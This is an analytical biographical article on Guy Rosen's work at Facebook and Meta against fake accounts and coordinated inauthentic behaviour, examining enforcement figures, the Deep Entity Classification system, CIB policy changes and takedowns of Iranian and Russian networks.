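# Guy Rosen on fake accounts and coordinated inauthentic behavior at Facebook

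## Who is Guy Rosen, and what was he responsible for?

Guy Rosen is an Israeli technology executive who led Facebook's work against abuse on its platform from about 2017. In June 2022 he became the first chief information security officer (CISO) of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and in June 2026 he announced that he was leaving. His teams built software that finds and disables fake accounts, which are profiles created to break the rules or personal profiles that represent something other than a person. They also worked against coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), Meta's term for coordinated efforts, centered on fake accounts, to manipulate public debate. A typical example is a government using Facebook accounts for invented citizens to sway another country's election.

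### From Onavo to Meta's security chief

Rosen came to Facebook when it bought Onavo, a start-up that analysed how people used mobile data. He had co-founded it with Roi Tiger, whom he met in Unit 8200 of the Israeli military. Calcalist's *Guy Rosen, Meta’s CISO and top Israeli executive, announces departure* dates the founding to 2009, while a speaker biography from the conference Startupfest dates it to 2010. According to the Israeli business paper Globes, Facebook paid $150 million for Onavo in 2013 and made it the basis of its research centre in Israel. Onavo's work also became the basis of a VPN app, a tool that routes a phone's traffic through another company's servers. The app collected information about which other apps and websites people used, and reportedly helped Facebook spot competitors worth buying or copying. Facebook said in February 2019 that it would discontinue the app.

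Rosen spent his first few years at Facebook working on internet access in poorer countries. He told SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* that he returned to security in 2017 as head of what Facebook calls integrity, which means setting and enforcing rules against abuse on the platform. An interviewer for Calcalist had put the start of that work in 2016. By March 2018 his title was vice president of product management and, in a press call that Facebook (2018) transcribed, he introduced himself as someone who helped "coordinate all of the safety and security work". A company statement in March 2019, after the Christchurch shootings in New Zealand, called him vice president of integrity. Heavy (2019) reported that a Guardian journalist noticed the new title and that Facebook changed it back without explaining either change. Later that year he was signing company posts as vice president of integrity.

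In 2022 Rosen became Meta's chief information security officer (CISO), a post that Reuters' *Meta names Guy Rosen chief information security officer* described as new to the company. The job added the protection of Meta's own systems and data from intruders to his responsibilities. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a memo quoted by PYMNTS that Rosen would be responsible for both addressing abuse on the platform and securing products, infrastructure and information. In a later podcast, Snyk's *The Intersection Of Integrity And Security With Guy Rosen*, Rosen said that separate teams under him still handled the two areas. He described CIB as an overlap between them, because dealing with it requires both a security specialist's understanding of adversaries and a decision about which behaviour the rules should forbid.

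In July 2026 Meta named Assaf Keren, previously chief security officer at the software company Qualtrics, as Rosen's successor. The Next Web's *Meta hires Assaf Keren from Qualtrics and PayPal* (2026) reported that Rosen would stay on as CISO for a transition of several months, and The National CIO Review's *Meta Appoints New Chief Information Security Officer* reported that Keren would work beside him before taking over. The handover appears to be complete. *אחרי 13 שנה* ("After 13 years"), published by the Israeli news site mako on 6 December 2026, described Rosen as formerly Meta's most senior Israeli and its first CISO, and reported that he was joining the board of the heart-health company Hello Heart. The article does not date the handover, which could have happened any time from late July to early December.

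### Why the job mattered after 2016

Russian groups used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election, and critics attacked the company for failing to detect them. Zuckerberg at first called it "crazy" to think that fake news on Facebook had influenced the vote, but he later conceded that the company had not done enough. Kabir reported in *New Mechanisms “Guarantee” Transparency Ahead of U.S. Midterm Elections, Facebook Executive Says* (2018) that Zuckerberg emailed Rosen at the end of 2017, days before setting the next year's budget, to ask how much money he needed. Rosen took this as proof that his work had become the company's top priority.

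He gave the same account to Frontline, the US public television documentary series, on 5 September 2018. In the transcript, *Guy Rosen*, he described a move from reactive to proactive work. At first, users reported material they found objectionable and reviewers decided whether it broke the rules. Rosen's team built the tools for both reporting and review. The company then began using software to look for rule-breaking material before anyone complained. Users sent in millions of reports each week, and each report, paired with the reviewer's decision, could be used to train the software.

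Progress varied by type of content. Facebook's systems flagged 96 percent of the nudity that the company removed and more than 99 percent of the terrorist propaganda, but only 38 percent of the hate speech in the first quarter of 2018, up from 23 percent in the quarter before. The interviewer, James Jacoby, took the 38 percent to be the share of hate speech that Facebook had removed. Rosen corrected him, explaining that software had flagged 38 percent of the removed hate speech first and users had reported the rest. He added that all of the problematic content had come down, but that can be true only of the content Facebook counted. The calculation leaves out posts that neither the software nor a user flagged. Every proactive rate the company publishes, including the one for fake accounts, has the same limitation.

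Rosen also said that Facebook was going "from 10,000 to 20,000 people" working on safety and security during 2018. Nathaniel Gleicher, the company's head of cybersecurity policy, gave the same two numbers to Frontline for an article on that year's midterm elections. Rosen did not break the total down by job, so it is a poor guide to how many people were working on fake accounts or covert networks. He compared the change to Facebook's switch from desktop computers to mobile phones. He said this one was bigger, and also harder because adversaries were trying to get around whatever the company built.

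Jacoby pressed Rosen on whether the whole task was impossible, and on Myanmar, where people had warned Facebook as early as 2015 that genocide was possible. Rosen said the company had been too slow, then listed improvements. For example, software now flagged 52 percent of the hate speech Facebook removed there, up from 13 percent the year before. Answering with a measurement was characteristic of him. He said his teams used metrics to see what two billion people were experiencing and where the gaps were. Publishing the metrics, he argued, would let outsiders debate whether they were the right ones and hold Facebook accountable for its progress. The argument is good, but its strength depends on whether outsiders can check the numbers, and Facebook both chose the measures and calculated them.

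### Fake accounts, CIB and foreign interference

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* uses "fake account" to mean either an account created with malicious intent to violate the rules or a personal profile that represents a business, an organisation or a non-human entity, such as a pet. A dog's profile therefore counts as fake even if its owner meant no harm. The owner should have created a Page, the format Facebook offers for anything that is not a private person.

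CIB is narrower. Sheryl Sandberg (2018), then Facebook's chief operating officer, told the US Senate that the people involved "misled others about who they were and what they were doing". Later versions of the written policy described CIB as efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the centre. The current text, in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines it as a particularly sophisticated form of deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The page's change log shows that Meta at one point added the condition that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", and later removed it. On the wording alone, an elaborate operation with some other aim might now qualify, as it might have under Sandberg's description, which specified no aim.

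The same policy defines foreign interference as CIB whose operators are in a different country from the audience they target. An older version defined it by whether the operators worked on behalf of a foreign or government actor, so the same network could count as foreign interference in one year but not in another.

Facebook acts against manipulation campaigns for disguising who is behind them, whether or not what they share is true. Gleicher wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of their content is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if it came from the people it seemed to come from.

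Two hypothetical cases show how the problems of fake accounts and coordinated inauthentic behavior differ. In the first, a spammer's script registers a million Facebook accounts in one afternoon from the same internet address. Software detects the pattern and disables every account within minutes, before any of them has sent a message. In the second, a foreign state agency spends a year on forty personas, each with a face, a home town, a job and a few hundred friends. They post about football and the price of bread, and between them they run several Pages with 200,000 followers. A month before an election, they begin to write about one of the candidates. Investigators find and remove all forty.

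Facebook would report disabling 1,000,040 fake accounts, and the state's operation would make up 0.004 percent of them. If the investigators had missed it, the total would be almost the same, and software that caught only the spam would have stopped more than 99.99 percent of the fakes. The spam half of the example is close to one used by Alex Schultz, then Facebook's vice president of analytics. In *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, Schultz (2019) pointed out that a million such sign-ups would raise the number of removals even though the accounts never became active and nobody saw them. The estimated share of active accounts that are fake would barely reflect the forty personas either, because Facebook had 2.3 billion users in 2019, and forty is fewer than two in every hundred million.

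Rosen drew the same distinction when he described this work, which he called Sisyphean, to Globes in April 2019. He said artificial intelligence was closing more than a million fake accounts a day, most of them at registration, while security researchers looked for the few sophisticated networks that had got through.

### The policy change of October 2019

Facebook at first handled all coordinated inauthentic behavior in much the same way. By October 2019 it had taken down more than 50 networks in a year, and many of the operators were domestic political groups, commercial firms or people seeking advertising money rather than foreign governments. Gleicher's post that month sorted the networks by who ran them.

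For a domestic campaign with no government involved, Facebook would remove the accounts, Pages and Groups directly taking part, both real and fake, and would normally disclose the case in a regular round-up. It would announce a case immediately only if the case related to a civic event such as an election, threatened imminent harm, or involved a new technique or a significant new actor. Facebook treated "foreign or government interference" more harshly. This category covered foreign-led efforts to manipulate debate in another country and operations that a government ran against its own citizens. Facebook promised to remove everything on the platform that belonged to the operation or to the people and organisations behind it, and to announce the removal when it happened. Spam and purchased engagement that did not rely mainly on fake accounts formed a third category, with penalties that could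 be as light as a warning.

Gleicher justified the split by saying that someone inflating the popularity of posts in their own country may call for a different response from a foreign power. That seems reasonable, but the split also affected the public record. Facebook announced each foreign network separately on the day but usually left domestic ones for the round-up, so a reader who counted headlines would have overestimated how much of the problem came from abroad. Meta later divided the special class for governments into foreign interference and government interference, then deleted the second, so a state that deceives its own citizens now falls under the general heading of CIB.

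### Who spoke for what

Rosen did not sign that post or most of the announcements about individual networks. He told Snyk that engineers built the detection systems, policy staff wrote the rules, and operations staff ran the human review. He had historically worked on the engineering side. In public he spoke mainly about products, such as the labels on political advertisements, and about the enforcement figures.

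Gleicher, who joined in 2018 according to Frontline's *Nathaniel Gleicher*, was mainly responsible for work on covert networks, and his team coordinated the search for them across the company. Alex Stamos, chief security officer until August 2018, was responsible for this work before him. In *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?*, Stamos (2018) discussed how much a company can know about who is behind an attack.

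Schultz spoke for the measurement side. Campaign Asia's *Meta names new CMO and creates first chief data officer role* reports that Meta has since made him its first chief data officer. He was less enthusiastic than Rosen about some of the numbers. Eight months after Rosen made the case to Frontline for publishing metrics, Schultz wrote that reporting fake accounts "may be a bad way to look at things" and advised readers to watch the share of active accounts that are fake rather than the number removed.

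The boundaries between Rosen's and Gleicher's roles were loose. Rosen mentioned an Iranian network to Globes, and Gleicher quoted staffing totals. The distinction still matters for attributing claims, as does the one between the company's two main series of reports. The Community Standards Enforcement Report (the enforcement report) has given regular statistics since May 2018 on rule-breaking content and accounts, including how many fake accounts Facebook disabled. The Adversarial Threat Report (the threat report) describes particular networks that Meta has taken down, where they came from and whom they were trying to reach. The enforcement report has come out twice a year since 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), an unsigned summary of both, still lists Russia, Iran and China as the three leading sources of foreign influence operations.

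## How did Facebook detect fake accounts, and what do Rosen's figures show?

Facebook often said that it blocked millions of fake accounts every day. Samidh Chakrabarti, the product manager for its election work, said so on the March 2018 press call that Facebook transcribed. Rosen opened and closed that call but left the topic of fake accounts to Chakrabarti. Rosen made the claim himself in May, in *Using Technology to Remove the Bad Stuff Before It's Even Reported* (2018), a post for the company's developer conference.

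Rosen was more cautious about artificial intelligence in general. Two weeks later, introducing the first enforcement report in *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time*, he wrote that AI was "still years away from being effective for most bad content". Software could not yet tell whether someone was pushing hate or describing hate they had suffered. It also needed a lot of training data, which Facebook often lacked for less widely used languages and rarely reported kinds of abuse. In the conference post, Rosen had said that Facebook could usually do more in English, where its data set was biggest.

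These limits apply mainly to judging what a post means. Fake accounts can be detected from how they were registered and how they behave, and Chakrabarti had said that Facebook's software found suspicious behaviour "without assessing the content itself". Rosen said fake accounts were difficult to stop because their makers kept changing tactics to get around Facebook's controls.

### From sign-up to removal

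Schultz described three points at which Facebook stops a fake account. The first is before the account exists, when Facebook looks for signs that someone is creating accounts in bulk from one place and may block a range of internet addresses from reaching the site. Facebook cannot count the sign-ups this prevents, so the "millions" a day is an estimate, and the published number of accounts Facebook acted against excludes them.

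When other accounts do register, software checks them for suspicious email addresses and actions, and for other traits of fakes that Facebook has removed before. Most of the accounts that Facebook disables are caught at this stage, within minutes of registration, and these do count as actioned.

Some fake accounts show no such signs and become established. Facebook gives them the benefit of the doubt until its software detects abuse or a user reports them. If Facebook then disables an account, it counts as actioned too. Until then, the account counts toward the prevalence estimate if it is active.

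Schultz defended this leniency by arguing that a new user who sends a burst of friend requests may be a spammer but could also be a sociable teenager or an older person who has just come online. Facebook therefore let some doubtful accounts stay while it waited for better evidence, and Schultz expected that a small percentage of accounts would always be fake.

### Deep Entity Classification

Facebook built a system called Deep Entity Classification (DEC) to catch accounts that had got past simpler checks. VentureBeat (2019) reported that the company first described it publicly in October 2019, when it had already been running for two years. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), most of them Facebook employees, later explained in detail how it worked in *Deep Entity Classification*.

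DEC classifies an account largely by its connections to other accounts, devices and internet addresses. It follows these connections through several links to calculate more than 20,000 features for each account. A scammer can choose a fake profile's age, collect a believable number of friends for it and post at a normal rate, but has much less control over how many friend requests those friends send, or what other accounts do on the same devices and internet addresses. Trying to hide thousands of fake profiles among genuine users would produce many rejected friend requests, which ordinary software can spot.

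A model with so many inputs needs a great many examples, and human judgments are expensive because a reviewer has to consider hundreds of signals for each account. Xu and colleagues therefore trained DEC in two stages:

1. A neural network learned from a large set of rough labels, including about 30 million for fake accounts. These came from user reports, automatic rules and attacks that Facebook had already identified. When reviewers checked a sample of the rough labels, 90 to 95 percent were right. The network learned to compress the thousands of features into a few dozen numbers.
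2. A small set of decision trees took those numbers and learned from 240,000 accounts that people had labelled by hand, half of them abusive. The trees produced the final score.

In Facebook's own test, the researchers ran DEC on 60,000 active accounts, half of them abusive. These were the hardest cases, because they had already passed the company's early checks. The researchers set DEC so that 95 percent of the accounts it flagged were abusive. At that setting it found 50 percent of the abusive accounts, while a version without the second stage found 22 percent. A model that looked only at each account's own behaviour could not reach 95 percent accuracy in its flags at any setting. On a random sample of all active accounts, which included easier cases, DEC found 98 percent of the abusive ones.

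Xu and colleagues also estimated DEC's effect on the live site. Reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users each day for a month and found that an average of 3.8 percent of accounts were abusive. Adding back the accounts that only DEC caught raised the figure to 5.2 percent. This implies that DEC reduced the share of abusive accounts by about 27 percent ((5.2 − 3.8) / 5.2), compared with the 20 percent that VentureBeat reported in 2019. The calculation assumes that Facebook's other systems would not have caught those accounts later. "Abusive" also covers the hijacked accounts of real people, so the 3.8 percent is not the same measure as the published prevalence of fake accounts.

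The researchers saw no sign during that month that attackers were adapting to DEC, although Facebook had seen them adapt to earlier systems within hours. The researchers also considered a harder case, in which an attacker creates groups of connected fake accounts and so controls some of the accounts linked to each one.

### What the numbers count

Rosen published the 2018 figures in the post that introduced the first enforcement report. He gave the next set in May 2019, in *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards*. He gave the figure for late 2020 in *How We're Tackling Misinformation Across Our Apps*, an article written for a congressional hearing in March 2021. The later figures come from unsigned company documents, namely a report that Meta (2026) filed under the European Union's code on disinformation and evidence that Meta (2026) sent to a committee of British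 MPs.

| Quarter | Fake accounts actioned | Estimated prevalence | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | 694 million | – | – |
| Q1 2018 | 583 million | 3–4% | Active accounts |
| Q4 2018 | 1.2 billion | – | – |
| Q1 2019 | 2.19 billion | 5% | Monthly active accounts |
| Q4 2020 | More than 1.3 billion | – | – |
| Q4 2024 | 1.4 billion | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 687 million | – | – |
| Q3 2025 | 692 million | 4% | Daily active people |
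| Q4 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% | Daily active people |

Meta reported that prevalence held steady in most policy areas in the first half of 2026, and fake accounts were not one of the two exceptions it named.

The 5 percent figures for 2019 and 2025 are not directly comparable because Facebook changed the base from everyone active in a month to people active on a given day. An account that someone opens once a week counts in every monthly total but in a daily total only on the day it is opened. The newer method therefore gives a lower percentage if fake accounts are less active than real ones, and a higher one if scripts run them every day.

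The first quarter of 2019 shows how the three measures differ. Facebook had 2.38 billion monthly active users, of which 5 percent, or about 119 million, were fake. Some of these were harmless profiles for pets or businesses. Over the same three months, Facebook disabled 2.19 billion accounts, nearly as many as it had users. This was possible because it removed most of them before they could count as active.

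The proactive rate was 99.8 percent, which means users reported the other 0.2 percent, about 4 million of the 2.19 billion removed accounts, before Facebook found them. The calculation excludes the 119 million fake accounts that remained on the site, just as it excludes hate speech that nobody flagged. Rosen wrote in the May 2019 post that the rate typically reflects how effective AI is, but for fake accounts it also reflects how many of them are crude. Users have little chance to report a profile that lasts two minutes. If 2 billion of the removed accounts were that short-lived, and users reported 4 million of the remaining 190 million, the proactive rate for accounts that people had a real chance to see would be about 98 percent.

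The million crude sign-ups in Schultz's example would have raised that quarter's removals from 2.190 to 2.191 billion, and a hundred million would have raised them by almost 5 percent. Neither would have changed prevalence. For this reason Schultz called the removal count "very skewed by simplistic attacks". The published prevalence figure can also fail to reflect more than a small network. If a million more well-made fakes had survived that quarter, prevalence would have risen from 5.00 to 5.04 percent, and Facebook would still have published 5. Starting from exactly 5 percent, the rounded figure would reach 6 only with more than 12 million extra survivors.

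By prevalence, Facebook's preferred measure, the problem grew between early 2018 and early 2019. The estimated share of fakes among active accounts rose from 3–4 percent to 5 percent, even though quarterly removals almost quadrupled. That implies an increase from 66–88 million fakes, based on about 2.2 billion monthly users in early 2018, to about 119 million. Schultz acknowledged the rise in prevalence. Rosen reported the 5 percent without comparing it with the year before, and attributed the jump in removals to automated attacks.

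In the 2021 article, Rosen gave only figures that flattered Facebook and did not say how prevalent fake accounts were. He wrote that Facebook blocked millions of fake accounts each day, "most of them at the time of creation", and then that it had disabled more than 1.3 billion "of them" in three months. This wording conflates blocked sign-ups with disabled accounts, which he had carefully distinguished in 2018 by saying that the blocked sign-ups were in addition to the disabled accounts.

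Critics can use the same totals against the company. PPC Land (2026) reported that VAB, a trade body, added Meta's quarterly figures for 2025 to get 3.5 billion fake accounts and asked what that meant for advertisers. But a billion removals may result from a clumsy attack or a good defence, and the total alone doesn't show which.

### Outside checks on the figures

Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group (DTAG) in 2018 to assess the enforcement report. According to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), the group had seven academic members, chaired by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale. They received a fixed fee before writing anything, so that payment would not depend on their conclusions. Their assignment covered the first two enforcement reports, which came out before Facebook published the 2.19 billion figure.

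Rosen's May 2019 post said the group had found Facebook's approach and methodology "sound and reasonable" and had asked for more openness in some areas. This summary is fair, but it omits that the group had no means of confirming the results. In its published reply, Facebook (2019) stated that the members saw no user data and did not audit the data behind the metrics. They worked from confidential descriptions, more detailed breakdowns of the counts and conversations with the engineers. Rosen also left out a condition that Plumb (2019) reported in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*. The group found Facebook's way of auditing its content review well designed "if executed as described".

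The group's first recommendation was that Facebook publish accuracy rates. Facebook answered that "accurate" is hard to define because reasonable people disagree about ambiguous posts. That is a good answer for hate speech but a weaker one for fake accounts, because whether a profile represents a real person is usually a matter of fact, even when Facebook lacks the evidence to settle it. The group also asked for anonymised versions of the underlying data, and Facebook said it was exploring ways to provide them.

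The accounting firm EY later checked Meta's metrics and concluded that the company had stated them fairly. Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023) dates EY's testing to between October 2021 and March 2022, with publication that May. EY's check is better evidence than the 2019 review that Meta calculates the numbers as it says it does, but it doesn't show whether Meta's reviewers can recognise a skilful fake. The prevalence estimate depends on their labels, so a fake account that convinces them is counted as genuine, however large the sample.

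Outsiders have complained about this dependence on judgment. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness called Facebook's way of estimating fake accounts "extremely unclear". The witness noted that Facebook had told the US financial regulator in its filings that the estimates required "significant judgment", and that its enforcement report used different metrics and units from those filings. The prevalence figure for fake accounts also leaves out duplicate accounts. Rappler, summarising a Financial Times report of November 2019, noted that Facebook put duplicates at 11 percent of its 2.45 billion monthly users, or about 270 million accounts, and fakes at 5 percent.

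### Wrongful removals

Facebook published data on appeals for the first time in May 2019, showing how much removed content users had contested and how much the company had restored. Rosen presented appeals as a way of correcting mistakes. The data covered every policy area in the report except fake accounts, so there was no public count of people who had lost genuine profiles that Facebook mistook for fakes.

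The paper by Xu and colleagues offers a partial substitute. During a month of live use, at least 97 percent of the accounts that DEC flagged were really abusive, and often more than 98 percent. Those are good results, but 2 or 3 million of every 100 million flagged accounts would still have done nothing wrong, and Facebook credited DEC with removing hundreds of millions of accounts.

Meta began publishing its own error rate in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), six years after the advisory group had asked for one. The size of the rate depends on the denominator. Meta said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items that people produced in a quarter, though 0.1 percent of 200 billion is still 200 million. It also put its precision on Facebook, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, at about 91 percent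 at the end of June 2026, which implies that roughly nine actions in a hundred were mistakes. Neither figure isolates fake accounts, where the large number of crude sign-ups would probably make the rate look better.

Automation has also caused errors in bursts. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called a very brief period. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that owners who appealed often had to deal with more AI. The Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has agreed to examine how the company disables accounts for the first time.

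### The Temu accounts

The defences apparently failed to stop the accounts in a case from 2026. Online Risk Labs, a Czech research group, studied advertising by the online marketplace Temu on Facebook and Instagram over the 16 months to April 2026. Temu used partnership ads, in which a creator promotes a brand in a post and the brand pays Meta to show the post more widely. IBTimes UK's *Temu's $962M Meta Ad Blitz Under Fire* (2026) put the estimated spending at $962 million and reported that 47 of the leading creators were based in Russia and China.

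The researchers judged about 73 of the 100 accounts carrying the most Temu ads to be probably fake. Edwards (2026) reports in *Temu axed its $1 billion network of fake accounts on Meta* that they relied on outward signs such as nonsensical names, frequent name changes and unexpected locations. They may have misjudged some accounts, since only Meta can see how someone registered and operated an account. Neither Meta nor Temu responded to Fortune's questions.

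Fortune published the first story on 31 August. By 4 September, 90 of the accounts carried no Temu advertising, and Temu's partnership ads fell from 115,114 in the week of 17 August to 64,008 in the week of 7 September. Temu appears to have caused the change by withdrawing its money, and Edwards did not report that Meta had removed the accounts.

The most heavily used one belonged to "Ya Lilly", who had 183,000 followers on Instagram and 129,000 on Facebook, and whose posts ran in 278,000 Temu ad campaigns. Edwards called the account almost certainly fake. Meta's fake-account figures cover only Facebook, so they exclude the Instagram profile.

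## What did Rosen say about Russia, Iran and the networks Facebook removed?

When Rosen spoke publicly about covert networks, he usually said how many Facebook had removed in total, as part of a wider account of the company's election work, and left the details to Gleicher.

### Rosen's statements from 2018 to 2023

On the March 2018 press call that Facebook transcribed, Rosen began with the 2016 US election, when "foreign actors tried to undermine the integrity of the electoral process". He named no country. The four tasks he listed for future elections were combating foreign interference, removing fake accounts, making advertising more transparent and reducing false news. Stamos, who spoke next, said that groups trying to make money had produced most of the misinformation Facebook had found, by both quantity and reach. Rosen probably put foreign interference first more because of how seriously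 Facebook took it than because of how much of it there was.

Rosen, Harbath and colleagues (2019) announced in *Helping to Protect the 2020 US Elections* on 21 October 2019 that Facebook had removed three networks from Iran and one from Russia that morning, and that it had taken down more than 50 networks in the past year. The other signatories were Katie Harbath, who directed public policy for elections; Gleicher; and Rob Leathern, a director of product management. Gleicher alone signed the separate post that described the four networks.

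On 7 October 2020, four weeks before the US election, Rosen opened another press call. He said that the company had disrupted more than 100 CIB networks since 2016, according to Facebook's (2020) transcript. Many of those networks were domestic, but a listener could easily have taken them all to be foreign, because Rosen gave the number while listing what Facebook had done to secure elections, including "disrupting interference". In *Preparing for Election Day*, published the same day, Rosen (2020) described the operations centre where Facebook's specialists investigated foreign and domestic interference.

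Rosen used the number again in his March 2021 article, writing that Facebook had removed "over 100 networks" in the past three years. This time he made clear that they included domestic operations. The change from "since 2016" to "the past three years" makes little difference, because Facebook announced very few takedowns before 2018. But because both figures are the same rounded minimum, they don't show how many networks Facebook removed in the five months between them.

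Two years later, in *Meta's Q1 2023 Security Reports*, Rosen (2023) announced action against six CIB networks. They came from seven countries, including Iran, China and the United States, but not Russia. Most of their targets were abroad. Three of the networks were linked to private entities, including an IT company in China and a US marketing firm. Rosen wrote that Meta had removed most of the six before they could build authentic audiences, an argument Gleicher had been making since 2020.

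### How a takedown works

The leads behind Facebook's takedowns often come from outside the company. In July 2018 the US cybersecurity firm FireEye told Facebook about "Liberty Front Press", a network of Facebook Pages with related accounts on other services. Gleicher (2018), in *Taking Down More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, wrote that this tip started the investigation that led Facebook to remove 652 Pages, groups and accounts from Iran that August. Facebook removed another 783 the following January. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Iran*, wrote that open-source reporting and information from "industry peers", whom he did not name, had helped. In *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Iran*, Gleicher reported that a second FireEye tip led to a smaller takedown in May 2019.

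Facebook also looked for leads itself. On the 2018 call, Chakrabarti described a tool that searched for Pages of foreign origin spreading "inauthentic civic content" and sent suspicious ones to the security team for manual review. Facebook first tried the tool around Alabama's 2017 special Senate election and found political spammers from Macedonia who appeared to be motivated by money.

Investigators then trace whatever is connected to the lead. They linked Liberty Front Press to Iranian state media through public website registration records, related internet addresses, and Pages that shared administrators. "Quest 4 Truth", which was part of the network, claimed to be an independent Iranian media organisation but had links to Press TV, a state-affiliated English-language news network. The search also led to two more sets of accounts, one of which had tried to hack people and spread malware.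 Facebook had discovered the other in August 2017, a year before removing it.

Some of that delay may have been deliberate. Chad Greene, Facebook's director of security, explained in the same 2018 post that removing a network too early warns its operators while investigators are still learning how they work. His team therefore tended to wait until further analysis produced little new information. It acted sooner if someone was in physical danger, and sometimes because an election or other event was approaching. In other cases it held off until just before an event, to give the operators less time to regroup. Waiting also lets the network keep reaching people.

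Facebook removes networks for how their operators behave rather than for what they post. Gleicher's examples from the January 2019 network included posts about a women's hiking campaign in Saudi Arabia and cheaper phone calls between Tunisia and Algeria, but its operators coordinated with one another and used fake accounts to pass as locals. Rosen and his co-signatories announced in October 2019 that Facebook would label, rather than remove, media outlets that were open about who they were but under the editorial control of a government.

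Facebook then removes the whole network at once, because removing accounts piecemeal makes it easier for a group to return, according to Meta's *Security* page. The company also tells law enforcement and other technology firms what it has found, since most operations use several services. Meta and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now share information with each other. Meta passed on details of a Russian network aimed at Africa, and OpenAI removed the operators from its own services. A tip from OpenAI helped Meta find a Russian operation that had invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", with its own index of national sovereignty.

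Operators usually try to come back after a removal, so Meta builds what investigators learn into its automated detection. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives an example from late 2025. The company had removed an Iranian network aimed at the United States, in which elaborate "creator" personas, including a political scientist with a PhD, produced posts and simpler "amplifier" accounts made the posts look popular. The operators soon returned to Instagram with hastily made accounts that did little except comment. Some of these had switched to discussing protests inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and stayed inactive, probably for later use. Software removed some of the new accounts, and investigators removed the others they had linked to the network.

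Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in August 2026, says that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Meta no longer describes disruption as a way to get rid of such operations for good, and now aims to make returning take more resources than the operators can spare.

### Were networks caught earlier than in 2016?

Gleicher told reporters on the October 2020 call that the Russian campaigns of 2016 had come to light only in the months after the election, whereas Facebook was now catching such operations months before a vote and sometimes more than a year before. He also said that networks were getting smaller and reaching fewer people because they had less time to build an audience. As evidence, he cited five networks that Facebook had reported in late September 2020, three from Russia, one from China and one from the Philippines. He said most had a "very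 limited following globally" when Facebook removed them, but he gave no numbers on the call. The Russian networks had links to the people behind DCLeaks, an operation that published hacked material during the 2016 campaign.

The company's published figures on networks allow a rough check. The October 2019 figures below come from Gleicher's *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Iran and Russia*. Those for the August 2026 network aimed at the United States come from Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

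| Announced | Origin | Main audience | Accounts, Pages and Groups removed | Page followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Iran | Middle East, Latin America, UK, US | 652 | About 983,000 | More than 59,000 |
| January 2019 | Iran | At least 26 countries | 783 | About 2 million | More than 254,000 |
| May 2019 | Iran | No single country | 97 | About 21,000 | About 2,600 |
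| October 2019 | Iran | US, North Africa | 114 | About 7,700 | About 145 |
| October 2019 | Iran | Latin America | 58 | About 13,500 | About 60,000 |
| October 2019 | Iran | US | 14 | About 45 | About 7,300 |
| October 2019 | Russia | US | 51 | – | About 246,000 |
| March 2026 | Iran | US | 304 | About 15 | About 41,000 |
| March 2026 | Iran | Azerbaijan | 730 | About 4,000 | About 34,000 |
| August 2026 | Iran | Several African countries | 48 | About 12,800 | About 4,200 |
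| August 2026 | Iran | US | 35 | – | About 79,400 |

The 2018 follower figures add together three sets of accounts and may count some people more than once.

For Iran's Facebook Pages, the numbers fit Gleicher's argument well. The networks removed in August 2018 and January 2019 included accounts that were five to nine years old, with very large followings. No later Iranian network in the table had more than about 21,000 Page followers. We would also expect this pattern if Facebook had simply cleared a backlog of old networks once it began looking for them, which would still be progress.

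Instagram fits less well. The Russian network of October 2019 had 50 Instagram accounts and one Facebook account, and was linked to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind much of the 2016 activity. Its accounts posed as Americans, some in swing states, on both sides of political disputes. Facebook caught the network a year before the election, as one would expect from Gleicher's argument, but by then about 246,000 accounts were following it, roughly 60 percent in the United States. Gleicher wrote that the operators' efforts to hide had apparently made it difficult for many of the accounts to build a following. That may be true of most of the 50, but others must have had large followings, unless many of the followers were fake.

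A more basic problem with using small networks as evidence of early detection is that Facebook can measure only the networks it finds. The average size of a removed network would also fall if Facebook's investigators became better at catching small operations but kept missing large, careful ones.

Gleicher also explained the small operations as "perception hacking". He argued that because a large campaign was likely to be caught, operators were trying to persuade people that one was under way. A few dozen accounts could be enough if journalists or politicians then warned that foreigners were manipulating the vote, because voters might lose confidence in the result even though almost nobody had seen the posts. He counted hack-and-leak operations, in which someone steals documents and publishes them selectively, as a form of perception hacking.

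The risk he described is real, and it is a good reason for Facebook to publish a network's size when it announces the removal. But the idea makes his main argument harder to test, because a network with 200 followers could be either a large campaign that Facebook stopped early or a small one meant only to cause alarm. The company kept using the term, and *Meta cracks down on cyberespionage, warns of 'perception hacking'* (Peterson, 2022) reported the same warning before the 2022 midterm elections.

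### What a count of networks can show

Rosen's figure of "more than 100" counts the operations Facebook had found and removed. Nobody knows how many went undetected, so the figure can't show what share of all covert operations Facebook caught. The company publishes an estimate of the prevalence of fake accounts, but nothing similar for covert networks.

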